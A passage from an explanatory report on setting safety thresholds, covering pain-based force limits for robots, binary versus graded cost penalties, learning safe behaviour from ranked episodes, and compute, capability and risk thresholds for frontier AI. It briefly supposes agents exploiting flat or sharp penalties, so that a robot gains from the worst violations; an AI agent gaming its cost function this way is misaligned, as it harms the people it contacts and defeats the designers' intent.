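A benchmark could include simulated people and charge a cost of 1 whenever a contact exceeds the limit for that part of the body. It could also charge a graded cost, because Behrens and colleagues fitted a dose–response curve to their data:

chance of pain = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ln F − β)/α))

F is the force in newtons, and β and α are constants that depend on the body part and type of contact. Some body parts also need a correction for sex. The table compares the two costs for a blunt blow, using the proposed limits of 90 N for the temple and 250 N for the back of the hand.

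| Force | Temple, chance of pain | Temple, yes-or-no cost | Hand, chance of pain | Hand, yes-or-no cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 N | 36% | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 100 N | 80% | 1 | 8% | 0 |
| 200 N | 97% | 1 | 55% | 0 |

The graded penalty discourages a 200 N blow to the hand, which the yes-or-no penalty ignores even though it would hurt more than half of people. But the curve flattens as it approaches 100 percent. A 2,000 N blow to the temple carries hardly more penalty than a 200 N one, so if a robot is going to hit someone, slowing down barely reduces its penalty. The delivery robot had the same problem with its yes-or-no penalty.

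The curve gives the chance of slight pain, not the severity of an injury. A designer would also need a curve for injuries and a weight for comparing injuries with pain. These experiments cannot provide that curve because Behrens and colleagues stopped at the first sign of pain.

A sharp line is a reasonable choice when nobody can measure severity, or when an event is so bad that the limit is zero, but it is a poor one when the simulator already measures severity and the agent can gain from the worst violations.

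### A few prohibitions, or only an order

Designers can also combine the two approaches. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, contains a few absolute prohibitions and leaves most other decisions to judgement. Absolute prohibitions suit a language model better than some robots, because a model can obey them by declining to answer, whereas a drone in mid-air may have no safe action left.

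A prohibition settles how much weight a harm gets, but someone still has to decide what falls under it, which can be hard. One threshold in Anthropic's separate policy on dangerous capabilities covered models that could "significantly help" capable teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that many models already gave significant help if the phrase was taken literally, and said it would probably revise the wording.

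Another approach uses only judgements of which of two behaviours is safer. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, train agents to imitate recorded episodes without a measure of how unsafe any step is. They first train a scoring model on pairs of short clips, with the safer clip in each pair labelled. The model can then rank whole episodes from safest to least safe.

A ranking doesn't show where "safe" ends, so Haroon and Fleming also make a yes-or-no check of whether each of 200 random episodes went over budget. They want at most 25 percent of the selected episodes to be unsafe. The program starts with the top-scoring 15 percent, which would include about 30 of the 200 checked episodes. It certifies this group if four or fewer of the 30 are unsafe, because there would be less than a 10 percent chance of finding so few if more than a quarter of the group were unsafe. The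 program then tests larger groups until one fails.

Agents trained this way stayed within budget on 12 of 15 tasks. Agents that imitated only the truly safe episodes did equally well, but that method needs a label for every episode. The program could certify its selection on only four tasks, and the certificate covers the training episodes, not the agent's behaviour.

The comparisons may also have added little. A classifier trained on the 200 yes-or-no answers alone produced safe agents on 11 tasks, and training it on numerical costs instead did not improve it. This is modest evidence that yes-or-no labels can be enough, at least for recognising episodes that exceed a budget. The benchmark's cost function supplied all the labels, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of label people would find easier to give.

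### Thresholds for the most capable AI models

Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, face a similar choice between a quantity they can measure and the harm they care about. Koessler and colleagues describe a chain of proxies. The amount of computation used in training is easy to measure, and the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to select models for closer scrutiny. A model's capabilities are harder to test but are a better indicator of danger. Risk, the likelihood and severity of harm, matters most and is the hardest to estimate.

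Capabilities are an imperfect proxy because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. A threshold based on risk would account for these factors and could put cyberattacks and biological weapons on one scale. But there are few past incidents to learn from, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

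Somebody would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the precedents differ widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. For workplace disease, Korchevskiy, in *The Safety Threshold*, contrasts the level of 1 in 1,000 that OSHA took from the 1980 benzene ruling with the 1 in 10,000 that the research agency NIOSH uses. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) consulted 166 experts because it was still unclear which thresholds would suit AI.

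Companies also disagree about whether to compare a new model with a fixed baseline or with the models already available. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) warns that a moving baseline could allow "risk creep", in which each model adds a little risk to what others have made normal. A fixed baseline could put careful companies at a disadvantage if their competitors use weaker safeguards. If MLCommons updated the reference models for its chatbot grades, the grades could allow the same creep.

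Anterola and colleagues tried to work back from harm to a threshold. For each type of attack, they estimate

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

and add up the difference that AI makes. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview with public access, the total came to about $68 billion a year. Keeping it below $1 billion would mean cutting effective access to about 1.5 percent of the public level. These figures are illustrations, because Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves and left out the help that AI gives defenders.

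About 73 percent of the $68 billion came from phishing, email fraud and common malware. As with the warehouse robot, many small harms can add up to more than a few severe ones. A company trying to reduce this total quickly might focus on email fraud, although the threshold is meant to address catastrophic attacks. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to calculate a threshold.

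They base their lowest cyber line on the jump from no completed attacks to some, not on the dollar estimate, so they say it would stand even if the estimate changed. Higher lines separate models that can find software flaws from those that can break into well-defended systems. A series of lines like this records some differences in severity without anyone having to agree on a weight for each step.

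### What to state about a threshold

A benchmark's author could make a threshold much easier to judge by stating where it came from, which harm it represents, what it misses and when someone will review it. The table gives these details for two limits described earlier.

| | Humanoid speed limit, 1.41 m/s | Proposed limit for a blunt blow to the temple, 90 N |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Half the top speed of a robot trained without a constraint | 75th percentile of pain thresholds in 20 volunteers |
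| Harm represented | None | The onset of slight pain |
| Blind spots | The robot's mass, people nearby, how far it exceeds the limit | Anything worse than slight pain, children, other parts of the head |
| Review date | None given | None given |

"None" is an acceptable answer in the second row if the benchmark exists only to compare algorithms, but readers should be able to see it. Safety Gym's entry would be even shorter, because its budget of 25 is unexplained.

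The review should also have a trigger, in case the evidence changes before the scheduled date. For the speed limit, the trigger could be a new training method that changes the robot's top speed. For the temple, it could be the first large study of when blows begin to cause injury.
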